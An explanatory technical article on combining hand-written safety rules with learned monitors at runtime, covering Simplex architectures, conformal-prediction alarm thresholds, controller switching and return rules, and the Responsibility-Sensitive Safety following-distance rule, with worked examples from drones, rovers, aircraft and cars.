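# Combining hand-written safety rules with learned monitors at runtime

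## What a rule envelope and a learned monitor each do

Runtime assurance checks a machine's behaviour while it operates and overrides any command that would make it unsafe. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, road vehicles, robot arms and spacecraft. Interest has grown as such machines have come to depend on neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify or prove correct in advance. Testing alone is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites a commercial aviation standard under which developers must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No affordable number of test flights could establish that for a neural network.

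Designers commonly protect machines with rule envelopes and learned monitors. A rule envelope is the set of states or actions that hand-written, checkable rules permit. A learned monitor is a trained model that checks the machine's inputs, plans or behaviour and raises an alarm when it classifies them as unusual or unsafe.

A delivery drone, for example, carries parcels to landing pads. A neural network finds the pad and any obstacles in the camera images, and planning software uses the network's output to steer. Together these form the advanced controller, which does the task with high performance but which nobody can verify. The drone also has a baseline controller, a simple verified program that can brake and hover, and a decision module, which selects the controller that commands the motors. The drone's fallback is whatever it does after an alarm, such as hovering, landing elsewhere or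 calling a human operator.

### The rule envelope

A rule that the drone must not touch an obstacle is too weak to act on, because the drone can obey it until a collision is unavoidable. A drone two metres from a wall and closing at 10 metres per second has broken no rule yet, but no command can prevent it from crashing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules. In straight-line flight, a drone with speed *v* and maximum braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it is in the safe set at distance *d* from the wall as long as *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres. The decision module can leave the advanced controller in command beyond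 that distance, but must hand over to the baseline controller before the drone comes any closer.

Machines with more complicated motion often have no such formula. The alternative is to simulate the baseline controller forward from the current state and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere safe, such as a hover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter predicts the path of a fixed recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, and starts the recovery when that path, with a buffer, would meet the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the unverified controller is a human, as it was here, or software.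 For the same reason, the drone's makers can retrain its vision network without redoing the braking proof, though the proof still depends on the distances the network supplies.

That dependence makes the guarantee conditional. Violations are impossible if the state estimate is right and the model of the dynamics holds, but the proof guarantees nothing if either condition fails. For example, if the vision network overestimates the distance to the wall by 3 metres, the baseline controller starts braking at a measured 10 metres, which is really 7, and the drone hits the wall at about 5.5 metres per second. If the distance is right but a tailwind cuts the available braking to 4 metres per second squared, it hits at about 4.5 metres per second. Engineers can allow for both by assuming the worst values they consider possible. With a 3-metre error and the weaker braking, the drone has to start slowing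 at 15.5 metres. The guarantee then covers every case within the assumed limits, but none beyond them, and interventions happen earlier.

Some hazards break none of the hand-written rules. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drone landing pad covered in burning debris. The drone's state consists of quantities such as position, speed and orientation. The fire changes none of these, so the drone could make a flawless landing on the burning pad. The paper uses the term "semantic failure mode" for this kind of hazard, which depends on the context of the task and need not break any precise limit on the state.

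An engineer could add a rule against landing on fires. NeuroSymLand, a system for judging drone landing sites described in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (2025), has similar rules, such as one that counts a construction zone with a crane as unsafe. People can read and amend such rules easily, but somebody has to think of each hazard beforehand, and a learned perception system has to supply the facts the rules apply to. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that if perception leaves out a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but rely on a wrong description of the scene.

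### The learned monitor

A learned monitor works from examples instead of definitions. Many compute an anomaly score, which rises as an input looks less like the data on which the system has worked well, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A burning pad may score high simply because no earlier flight encountered one.

Other monitors learn from failures. For *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 flights in which a camera-guided quadcopter tried to pass through a gate. One person watched the replays and stopped the 45 in which the quadcopter seemed unlikely to make it through. The monitor compares each new camera image with the images where the person stopped a replay and with images from the good flights. It raises an alarm when the new image is similar enough to the bad ones.

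The guarantee for such a monitor is statistical and limits the share of unsafe cases it misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) requires the probability of an alarm in an unsafe situation to be at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε at 5%, at least 95% of dangerous approaches should trigger an alarm. Both groups set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses recorded examples to bound the error rate, provided new cases resemble the recorded ones. This takes little data. In Feldman and colleagues' version, 19 recorded failures are enough for a 5% bound.

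The bound is only an average, so it doesn't show whether today's approach is among the 5%. Misses may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues observe that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but much more to a company with a large fleet. It would likewise matter to a drone operator with a hundred aircraft in the same evening fog.

The theorem proves a property of the threshold, but no proof shows that the score is correct for the scene in front of the camera. The bound holds for any score, even a useless one, because a useless score pushes the threshold to a level where the monitor flags nearly everything. As Luo and colleagues note, a monitor that always raises an alarm satisfies the requirement trivially.

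The condition about resemblance is the most likely to fail in use. Engineers call it distribution shift when a model meets conditions that differ from those it was trained or calibrated on. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadcopter flying among pillars, a monitor built from 25 recorded crashes, and ε at 5%. When the recorded crashes came from both sides of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the test flights started on each side. When all the recorded crashes came from one side, the miss rate rose as more flights started on the other side. Likewise, a monitor calibrated on pads blocked by parked cars and dogs has no 5% bound for fires. An anomaly score works better on novel inputs, but it measures unfamiliarity, which is only a rough substitute for danger because a vision network can succeed on a strange image and fail on an ordinary one.

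### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a dangerous case that the monitor passes, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Suppose that the drone makes 1,000 landing approaches, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 harmless, and that its monitor gives each one an anomaly score between 0 and 1. With invented but plausible scores, four choices of threshold might give these results:

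| Alarm when the score exceeds | Misses (of 50 dangerous) | False alarms (of 950 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 (40%) | 10 (1%) |
| 0.6 | 10 (20%) | 38 (4%) |
| 0.4 | 3 (6%) | 133 (14%) |
| 0.2 | 1 (2%) | 380 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 also flags every approach that scores between those values, whether dangerous or harmless, and everything flagged before stays flagged. Misses therefore cannot increase, and false alarms cannot decrease. To reduce both, the designer needs a score that better separates dangerous approaches from harmless ones. Feldman and colleagues improved the score by comparing new cases with safe examples as well as unsafe ones, which cut false alarms while keeping the same bound on misses.

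Feldman and colleagues also give a way to choose ε. The share of all flights that go wrong without warning is at most ε times the share that go wrong at all. If 5% of approaches are dangerous and the operator will tolerate one dangerous approach in 1,000 without a warning, ε must be 2% or less. That requires the bottom row of the table, where the drone abandons 380 harmless deliveries to catch 49 dangerous ones.

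Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS. A lift door that reopens needlessly does almost no harm, while one that misses a person could injure them badly. In a study during Auto GCAS's development, a pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. The drone falls somewhere between, because one abandoned delivery does little harm but every diversion to an unfamiliar landing site brings its own risks.

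### Four ways to connect the layers

The most cautious arrangement lets either the rule envelope or the learned monitor trigger the fallback. A dangerous case gets through only if both miss it, so the combined miss rate cannot exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the higher of the two individual rates and at most their sum. Each layer's guarantee still holds, provided that the fallback stays inside the rule envelope.

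In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on a neural network that locates the runway in images from landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. A rule-based monitor rejected images taken when the aircraft's position or attitude lay outside a defined approach cone. A learned monitor rejected images on which the network's internal values differed from those recorded during correct detections. The rule-based monitor alone missed errors on 15.6% of all images and needlessly rejected 15.9%. The learned monitor alone missed errors on 16.2% and needlessly rejected 6.6%. When either could reject an image, missed errors fell to 12.7% and needless rejections rose to 20.3%. Adding a third monitor, which checked properties such as brightness and saturation, cut missed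 errors to 10.5% but raised needless rejections to 31.1%, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system. Their approach cone defines where the network should work, unlike a braking envelope, so the numbers are only a guide to what the drone's makers could expect.

The opposite arrangement starts the fallback only when both layers flag a problem. Its effect can be calculated from the same results, because the number of images both monitors flag equals the sum of their separate totals minus the number that at least one flags. Needless rejections would drop to about 2.2% of images. But of the 20.2% of images that were wrong, the pair would catch only 1.2 percentage points and miss the other 19. Requiring agreement also removes both guarantees. A drone approaching a wall too fast would keep flying if the camera image looked normal. The arrangement makes sense only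 where the fallback is hazardous, such as an emergency descent over a crowd, and even there it is a poor way to enforce a hard limit like stopping distance.

A learned monitor can also check the assumptions behind the rules. Zheng and colleagues favour this role, and their monitor tracks whether the conditions each component was designed for still hold. On the drone, it would look for fog or glare that could spoil the distance estimate, and an alarm would widen the braking margin or start the fallback. This reduces the misses that come from bad estimates. It does not help with a burning pad whose position the network measures correctly, and it adds false alarms whenever the estimate is sound despite the fog.

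How well a check on the assumptions works depends on how well the monitor matches the particular fault, as Dario and colleagues' second experiment shows. They degraded the images but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the rule-based monitor had nothing to detect. In medium fog, the network was wrong on 26.1% of images. The monitor that checked brightness and similar properties cut the errors that got through to 6.2%, but it also needlessly rejected 58.7% of all images. Under a medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6%, and 32.7% still got through.

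Rules can also check what a learned model proposes. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, suggests points for a drone's emergency landing that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". Some suggestions fall near people or cars, and others would need manoeuvres too tight for the drone. A conventional planner therefore looks for a path to each suggested point that the drone can fly without hitting anything. Sinha and colleagues restrict the learned part further by letting a language model choose only among recovery regions fixed in advance.

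Checking proposed responses does not reduce the original alarm's misses or false alarms, because it only addresses mistakes in the response. The check can reject a usable roof if the required clearances are generous, and no geometric test can detect that a roof is on fire. Ganai and colleagues therefore add a second learned check, which compares a description of the surroundings with hazards that a language model has listed beforehand, such as high temperature. The hard part of the judgement thus depends on a learned score again. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and cleared 98% of the safe ones.

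All four connections operate while the machine runs, but they depend on earlier work. Zheng and colleagues place a Simplex-style layer, which switches from the advanced controller to a verified one, below system architecture, testing and verification. Those activities supply the interfaces, alarm thresholds and safety constraints that the layer applies. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold calibrated by testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

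## Simplex architectures: handing control to a backup and taking it back

The delivery drone's software is divided into an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module, a design that comes from the Simplex architecture. Engineers introduced Simplex in the 1990s to try out new control software on running systems, with the old software ready to take over. Lui Sha set out the general principle in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

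Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. When the fast program finishes, the module checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the program is late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting instead of the fast program.

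Often nobody can tell from a steering command alone whether it is the right one. Sha's decision module therefore checks whether the baseline controller could still recover the machine after the command. If it could, the module lets the command through without judging its quality. The Boeing 777 has a comparable arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one can stabilise.

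### The switching rule

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) state the rule precisely in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Let *R* be the baseline controller's safe set, which the machine never leaves while that controller is in charge. When the machine is in state *s* and the advanced controller proposes command *a*, the decision module calculates *f*(*s*, *a*), the state one control period later. If that state lies outside *R*, the baseline controller takes over.

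The calculation extends one period ahead because the decision module acts only once per period, and a command it passes now will run until the next check. If the machine will still be in *R* at that check, the baseline controller can take over then, so waiting is safe. Otherwise, the module must switch now, while the machine is still in *R*. A machine that starts in *R* therefore stays there, whatever the advanced controller proposes.

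Phan and colleagues' simulated rover is a one-dimensional example of the rule. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. At speed *v* it is therefore in *R* if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.21 + *v*²/3.2 metres away, or 0.41 metres at top speed.

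Suppose the rover is 0.50 metres from a wall and the neural network commands steady top speed. At that speed the rover covers 0.08 metres per period, so it will be 0.42 metres away at the next check, and the decision module passes the command. At 0.42 metres, the same command would take the rover to 0.34 metres from the wall, so the module rejects it and the baseline controller brakes. The rover stops 0.22 metres from the wall. A module that checked only the current position would have passed the command at 0.42 metres, and the rover would have stopped 0.14 metres from the wall, inside the required clearance.

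Whether the module switches also depends on the network's command. At 0.4 metres per second and 0.32 metres from the wall, the module lets the rover hold its speed, because it will then be 0.28 metres away and need only 0.26. If the network commands full acceleration, the rover will be about 0.27 metres away but need 0.31, so the module switches.

For machines with more complicated motion, the module can simulate one period or compute every state the machine might reach during it. Shrinking *R* in advance by the furthest the state can move in one period takes less computation, but it makes the module switch earlier than necessary. On roads, the boundary can be a safe-distance formula such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Perception Simplex applies the same arrangement to obstacle detection.

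Builders sometimes omit the lookahead. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network to balance a pole on a rotating arm, with a conventional controller as backup. They checked only the current state, because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the safe set was cautious. This caused no failures in their experiments, but they acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the lookahead. The slowest complete cycle, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period, so their monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The monitor runs in a separate partition of the computer, which the network's software cannot corrupt.

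Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system in service on the F-16, works on a similar principle but uses only rules. Its baseline controller is a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which starts at the last safe moment so that it doesn't disturb pilots who are flying low on purpose. Because the switch comes so late, only the safety buffer protects against errors in the terrain data or the predicted path.

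### Checking the backup's plan during operation

Proving in advance that the baseline controller is safe is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. Engineers can calculate a suitable controller and switching rule when the dynamics and limits are linear, but no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof, so the baseline controller can be another neural network and can make mistakes.

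At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence that should end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If every state is safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out the advanced controller's command. If the sequence fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last stored sequence. It returns control to the advanced controller as soon as a new sequence passes.

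Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only safe ones. A module that rejected every sequence would also meet this condition but would be useless, so they prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the module never overrides the advanced controller if a safe continuation always exists after that controller's command, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

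They tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex with a 1,500-foot limit, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Four aircraft were safe either way, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex, which like Auto GCAS intervened only when it had to, let them come within 1,600 feet and fly straighter paths.

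The runtime check needs fast computers and an accurate model. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, but the module had to choose a command every two seconds. A late result does not endanger the aircraft, because the stored sequence continues, but the advanced controller temporarily loses control. An inaccurate model is more serious because it can cause the check to approve an unsafe sequence. In a simulation of seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors or disturbances by computing all the positions these might produce, which took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 tests did not allow for them.

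### Why the return is harder

In the original Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable for a trial of new software but impractical for a delivery drone, which would have to hover after its first alarm until an engineer intervened.

The switch to the baseline controller depends on what that controller can do, which engineers can study beforehand, but nobody can verify how the advanced controller will behave when it takes control back, often in the conditions where it has just failed. After an Auto GCAS recovery, a conscious pilot knows that something went wrong, whereas a fixed neural network will produce the same commands if it receives the same inputs again. If the decision module returns control as soon as the machine is safely inside *R*, the network may drive it straight back to the boundary. Repeated switching between the controllers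 makes motion jerky, wears out motors, and can destabilise a machine even when each controller is stable on its own.

Taking control back from the backup is not urgent. As long as the switching rule stays active, a mistaken return causes another switch to the backup, not an accident, so Phan and colleagues treat the choice of return rule as a matter of performance. The rule determines how often control switches and how long the machine has to use its slower backup.

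A common remedy is hysteresis, where the condition for returning control to the learned controller is stricter than the condition for leaving it in control. At top speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to its backup about half a metre from a wall, but it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. From there, even a network that heads for the obstacle at top speed will not trigger another switch for at least four control periods. Nesti and colleagues use an instability index for their pendulum that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

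Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the backup must stay in control. This limits how often control can change hands, but it doesn't depend on whether the original problem has gone. If the time is too short, the main controller takes over again while the problem remains, and if it is too long, the machine runs slowly for no reason. Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a rover that drives down corridors, needs an operator's approval to restart instead, so it can't resume its journey unattended. Its safety layer limits the speed as obstacles come closer and finally stops the rover. It stopped in time when the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it.

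Phan and colleagues try to remove the cause of the failure before returning control to the neural network. While the baseline controller drives the rover, the network keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. A simulation calculates where each command would have led, and a training algorithm adjusts the network accordingly. A command that would have taken the rover out of *R* scores −20,000, while one that would have reached the target scores 10,000. All other commands receive a smaller penalty that increases with the distance to the target.

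In 10,000 simulated runs through a field of 12 obstacles, the baseline controller took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates for the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed a command that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million extra steps of ordinary training achieved less. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the results mostly measure how well the network corrected its mistakes in a familiar setting.

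The retraining depends on including the network's own bad commands in its training data. In a separate experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each bad command with a safe one from the baseline controller and trained on the replacement. In all 1,000 test runs, the resulting networks proposed a command that would have taken the pendulum out of *R*, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never did. A safety layer that corrects errors without passing them to the training algorithm can leave the advanced controller dependent on that layer.

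### Dynamic Simplex

The switching rule guards against hazards that its model describes, and it switches only at the last moment. A learned monitor can prompt an earlier switch when a camera fails or the surroundings look unfamiliar. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) built such a system for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The advanced controller was a neural network that drove from camera images. The backup was an autopilot that used satellite positioning and the simulator's data on the route and traffic signs. One learned monitor detected blocked cameras, and another detected images unlike the training data.

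Whenever the road, weather, traffic or a monitor's output changes, the decision module scores both controllers. In simplified form, the score is

expected speed − estimated probability of collision.

A neural network trained on 111,800 simulated drives with each controller estimates both terms. If the backup has the higher score, the module starts the switch at once. This is quick but provides no guarantee, since a wrong estimate can keep the advanced controller in charge, and a fast controller can outscore a safer one. The design allows a verified switching rule alongside the score, but Luo and colleagues tested it without one and acknowledge that their learned method is not verifiable.

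The module has more time when returning control from the backup, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Each search runs 500 simulations of the next three stretches of road, including changes in weather and traffic, sensor faults and monitor alarms. A penalty that grows with the number of switches discourages switching back and forth. Hand-written rules also forbid returning control at intersections, on roundabouts and during lane changes. The search took 0.94 seconds on average, far too slow for an emergency but acceptable while the backup drives.

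Luo and colleagues drove each of four tracks 30 times with each arrangement. In one set of tests everything worked, and in another the central camera became permanently blocked at a random moment. The table shows how many of the 120 drives the car failed to finish.

| Arrangement | No fault | Camera blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 32 | 72 |
| Backup alone | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to backup, no return | 31 | 31 |
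| Switch and return, both by immediate score | 3 | 33 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 |

The backup failed 30 times, all on one suburban track that it never completed. The arrangement that never handed control back also failed there every time, so staying in backup mode was both slow and unsafe. A backup that fails like this cannot support the guarantee that Simplex normally provides. On the freeway track, where the backup worked, the median journey took 565 seconds without a return of control and 362 seconds with Dynamic Simplex. The neural network alone took 291 seconds but collided more often.

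Looking further ahead helped when the camera was blocked. Failures rose from 3 to 33 when the module used only the immediate score to decide when to return control, compared with 6 for Dynamic Simplex. But the search has to model the relevant hazard. It could account for a blocked camera because the monitor recognised blocked cameras and the simulations included them. It would not account for a fault that neither covered.

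### RADICS

In *RADICS*, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues keep a hard limit and add a second monitor to prompt earlier switches. They divide the system's states into safe, questionable, danger and failed regions. The advanced controller operates freely in the safe region, and the baseline controller always takes over in the danger region, which is wide enough for it to recover the system before failure. In the questionable region between them, the less confident the advanced controller is, the sooner the baseline controller takes over. Low confidence also delays the return to the advanced controller.

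The design works only for systems that deteriorate gradually. If a single command could cause disaster, the baseline controller would have to be in charge all the time. Wheatman and colleagues think this probably rules out self-driving cars. They tested RADICS on simulated traffic lights, where a neural network controlled the lights on a small grid with eight entry roads and a fixed timer served as the backup. The backup took over when the average speed of all cars fell below 4 metres per second. It returned control when the average rose above 5 metres per second, but only after at least 60 seconds.

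Every 10 seconds, the second monitor in this test used the recent flow of cars to simulate the next 100 seconds of traffic and forecast the average speed. A forecast below 4 metres per second also triggered the switch to the backup, and returning control to the network required a forecast above 5. Because this monitor did not measure the network's confidence, the experiment tests early warning by simulation and does not show whether a network's own uncertainty would work as well.

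The network had trained with 500 cars an hour on every entry road. After almost 17 minutes of this traffic, Wheatman and colleagues cut the flow to 100 cars an hour on all but one road for five minutes, then restored it for 20. These were the average speeds in metres per second:

| Controller | Usual traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Usual traffic again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
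| Neural network | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Network and timer, speed limit only | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| RADICS | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The unfamiliar traffic was lighter, so an engineer would probably not have listed it as a hazard, but it made the network perform far worse than the timer. When only the speed limit governed switching, control alternated between the two, because the network regained control each time the timer cleared the congestion and then caused it again. When forecasts were also used, they showed that the unusual flow was continuing, so the timer stayed in control. RADICS was still slower than the timer during the disturbance, because it switched only after some congestion had formed. The evidence comes from one small grid and one kind of disturbance, and average speed measures traffic flow rather than safety.

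### Several backups and an imperfect model

A single baseline controller is often a compromise, since a cautious one may recover from more situations but take longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) presents a Simplex design with several backups. Its example is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. One backup drives at up to 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and usually returns to the path sooner.

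Before deployment, Jäger and colleagues calculated a safe set for each backup and for many ranges of path curvature. During the drive, the decision module uses only the safe sets for the curvatures ahead, which permits more freedom than using one set that covers every possible bend. The advanced controller stays in control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. After a switch, the module can change to a faster backup once the robot enters that backup's safe set. The module never changes to a slower backup during the same recovery, so the backups cannot alternate endlessly.

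In the design by Jäger and colleagues, control returns to the advanced controller when the robot reaches an inner region around the path. They do not impose a dwell time, arguing that none is needed because a measure of the tracking error steadily decreases inside the region. However, they have proved this decrease only for the backups, so an unverified network could still drive the robot out again. Adding a hysteresis margin made no consistent difference in their simulations.

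With two backups, the advanced controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each backup was used alone. These figures come from 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement, in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. The simulation used the same equations as the proof. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within one metre of the path in every run.

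On the physical robot, the same one-period prediction let it stray as far as 11.4 metres. The equations omit effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot could already be beyond recovery when the module still predicted that it was safe. Predicting ten periods ahead was enough to keep the robot within the one-metre limit with either backup alone. With both, it still broke that limit in 3 of 43 interventions, and the failures occurred when the module chose the faster backup directly. Predicting fifteen periods ahead kept it within 0.7 metres in every test. Jäger and colleagues found these horizons by trial, so experiments support the one-metre limit on the real robot, but the proof does not cover it.

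Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 12 periods. In three runs, they counted an average of one backup intervention per run, excluding activations at the start and finish. No intervention lasted much longer than a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

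## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a distance rule that depends on perception

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot only had to follow a path, but a car must also allow for what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that define safe distances and the response required when a car breaches them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its principles resemble ordinary driving advice: keep clear of the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

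No rule can keep a car safe regardless of what other drivers do. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a car surrounded by others, which cannot avoid a collision if they close in. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers stay within stated limits, such as a maximum braking rate, and holds the car to the same principles. These assumptions make a proof possible and help to settle who is liable after a crash.

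Older safety systems such as automatic emergency braking use a cruder test, usually acting when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls to between one and two seconds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) point out in *Vision Zero* that if a car at 10 metres per second follows another at 9.99, a two-second threshold does not trigger the brakes until the gap is 2 centimetres. The test ignores the possibility that the front car might suddenly brake, which is the starting point of the RSS distance rule.

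### The safe distance, term by term

The rule requires the rear car to keep a gap large enough that it can stop without a collision by braking gently, even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car's speed is *v* and the front car's is *u*.

During the response time *ρ*, before its brakes act, the rear car covers *vρ*. In the worst case it is also accelerating at its maximum rate *a*, which adds ½*aρ*² and leaves it travelling at *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at the gentle rate *b* and needs a further (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* to stop. Meanwhile, the front car brakes at its maximum rate *B* and travels *u*²/2*B* before it stops. That distance counts in the rear car's favour, because the front car comes to rest that much further along the road. The safe distance is therefore

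*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, gentle braking of 4 and hard braking of 8. The table shows each term of the calculation, first for these values and then with the front car travelling at 18 metres per second.

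| Term | Front car at 20 m/s | Front car at 18 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from acceleration | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's gentle braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 57.8 m |
| Front car's hard braking | −25.0 m | −20.3 m |
| **Safe distance** | **43.2 m** | **47.9 m** |

Most of the 43-metre safe distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes gently. If it were sure to brake at 8 metres per second squared, like the front car, about 14 metres would be enough. Even with gentle braking, the distance falls from 43 to 34 metres if the response time is 0.3 seconds and the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, values that Hasuo quotes from earlier work. Choosing these numbers is partly a judgement about how much risk and delay are acceptable on the road.

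The rear car has only an estimate of the front car's speed, which its perception system computes from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Suppose the estimate is 20 metres per second but the true speed is 18. The rule then gives a safe distance of 43.2 metres, although the rear car needs 47.9. Suppose also that the rear car follows at 43.2 metres and the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. If the rear car accelerates through the response time and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary front car at about 6.2 metres per second, or 22 kilometres per hour.

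Braking at 4.4 metres per second squared instead of 4 would have prevented that crash, so a car with some braking in reserve can avoid a crash despite a small speed error. Underestimating the car's own speed has a larger effect. An error of 1 metre per second makes the calculated distance almost 6 metres too short, compared with about 2.4 metres for an error of the same size in the front car's speed. If perception misses the front car, the rule has no gap to check.

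Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that engineers should judge sensing errors by their effect on the whole vehicle, and that a safety model such as RSS shows which errors matter. In the example, the speed error doesn't matter at a gap of 100 metres, which is safe at either speed. It matters at 45 metres, because that gap passes the test with the reported speed but fails with the true one. This method is useful for sorting errors in recorded drives, where engineers can establish the true speed afterwards, but less useful in the car, where only the estimate is available. Weast also recommends combining different kinds of sensors to make such errors rarer.

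### The proper response and the conditional safety lemma

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must carry out what RSS calls the proper response: it starts to brake within the response time, at the gentle rate or harder, and continues until it has stopped or regained a safe distance. Regaining a safe distance often takes only a moment. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the gap falls just below the required 43.2 metres, a quarter of a second of braking slows the rear car to 19 metres per second, at which it needs only 37.4 metres.

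Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) call the central result the conditional safety lemma in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*. Under this lemma, if the distance condition holds when the car begins the proper response, the car will not collide while carrying it out. Current positions and speeds are therefore enough to check whether the response will be safe.

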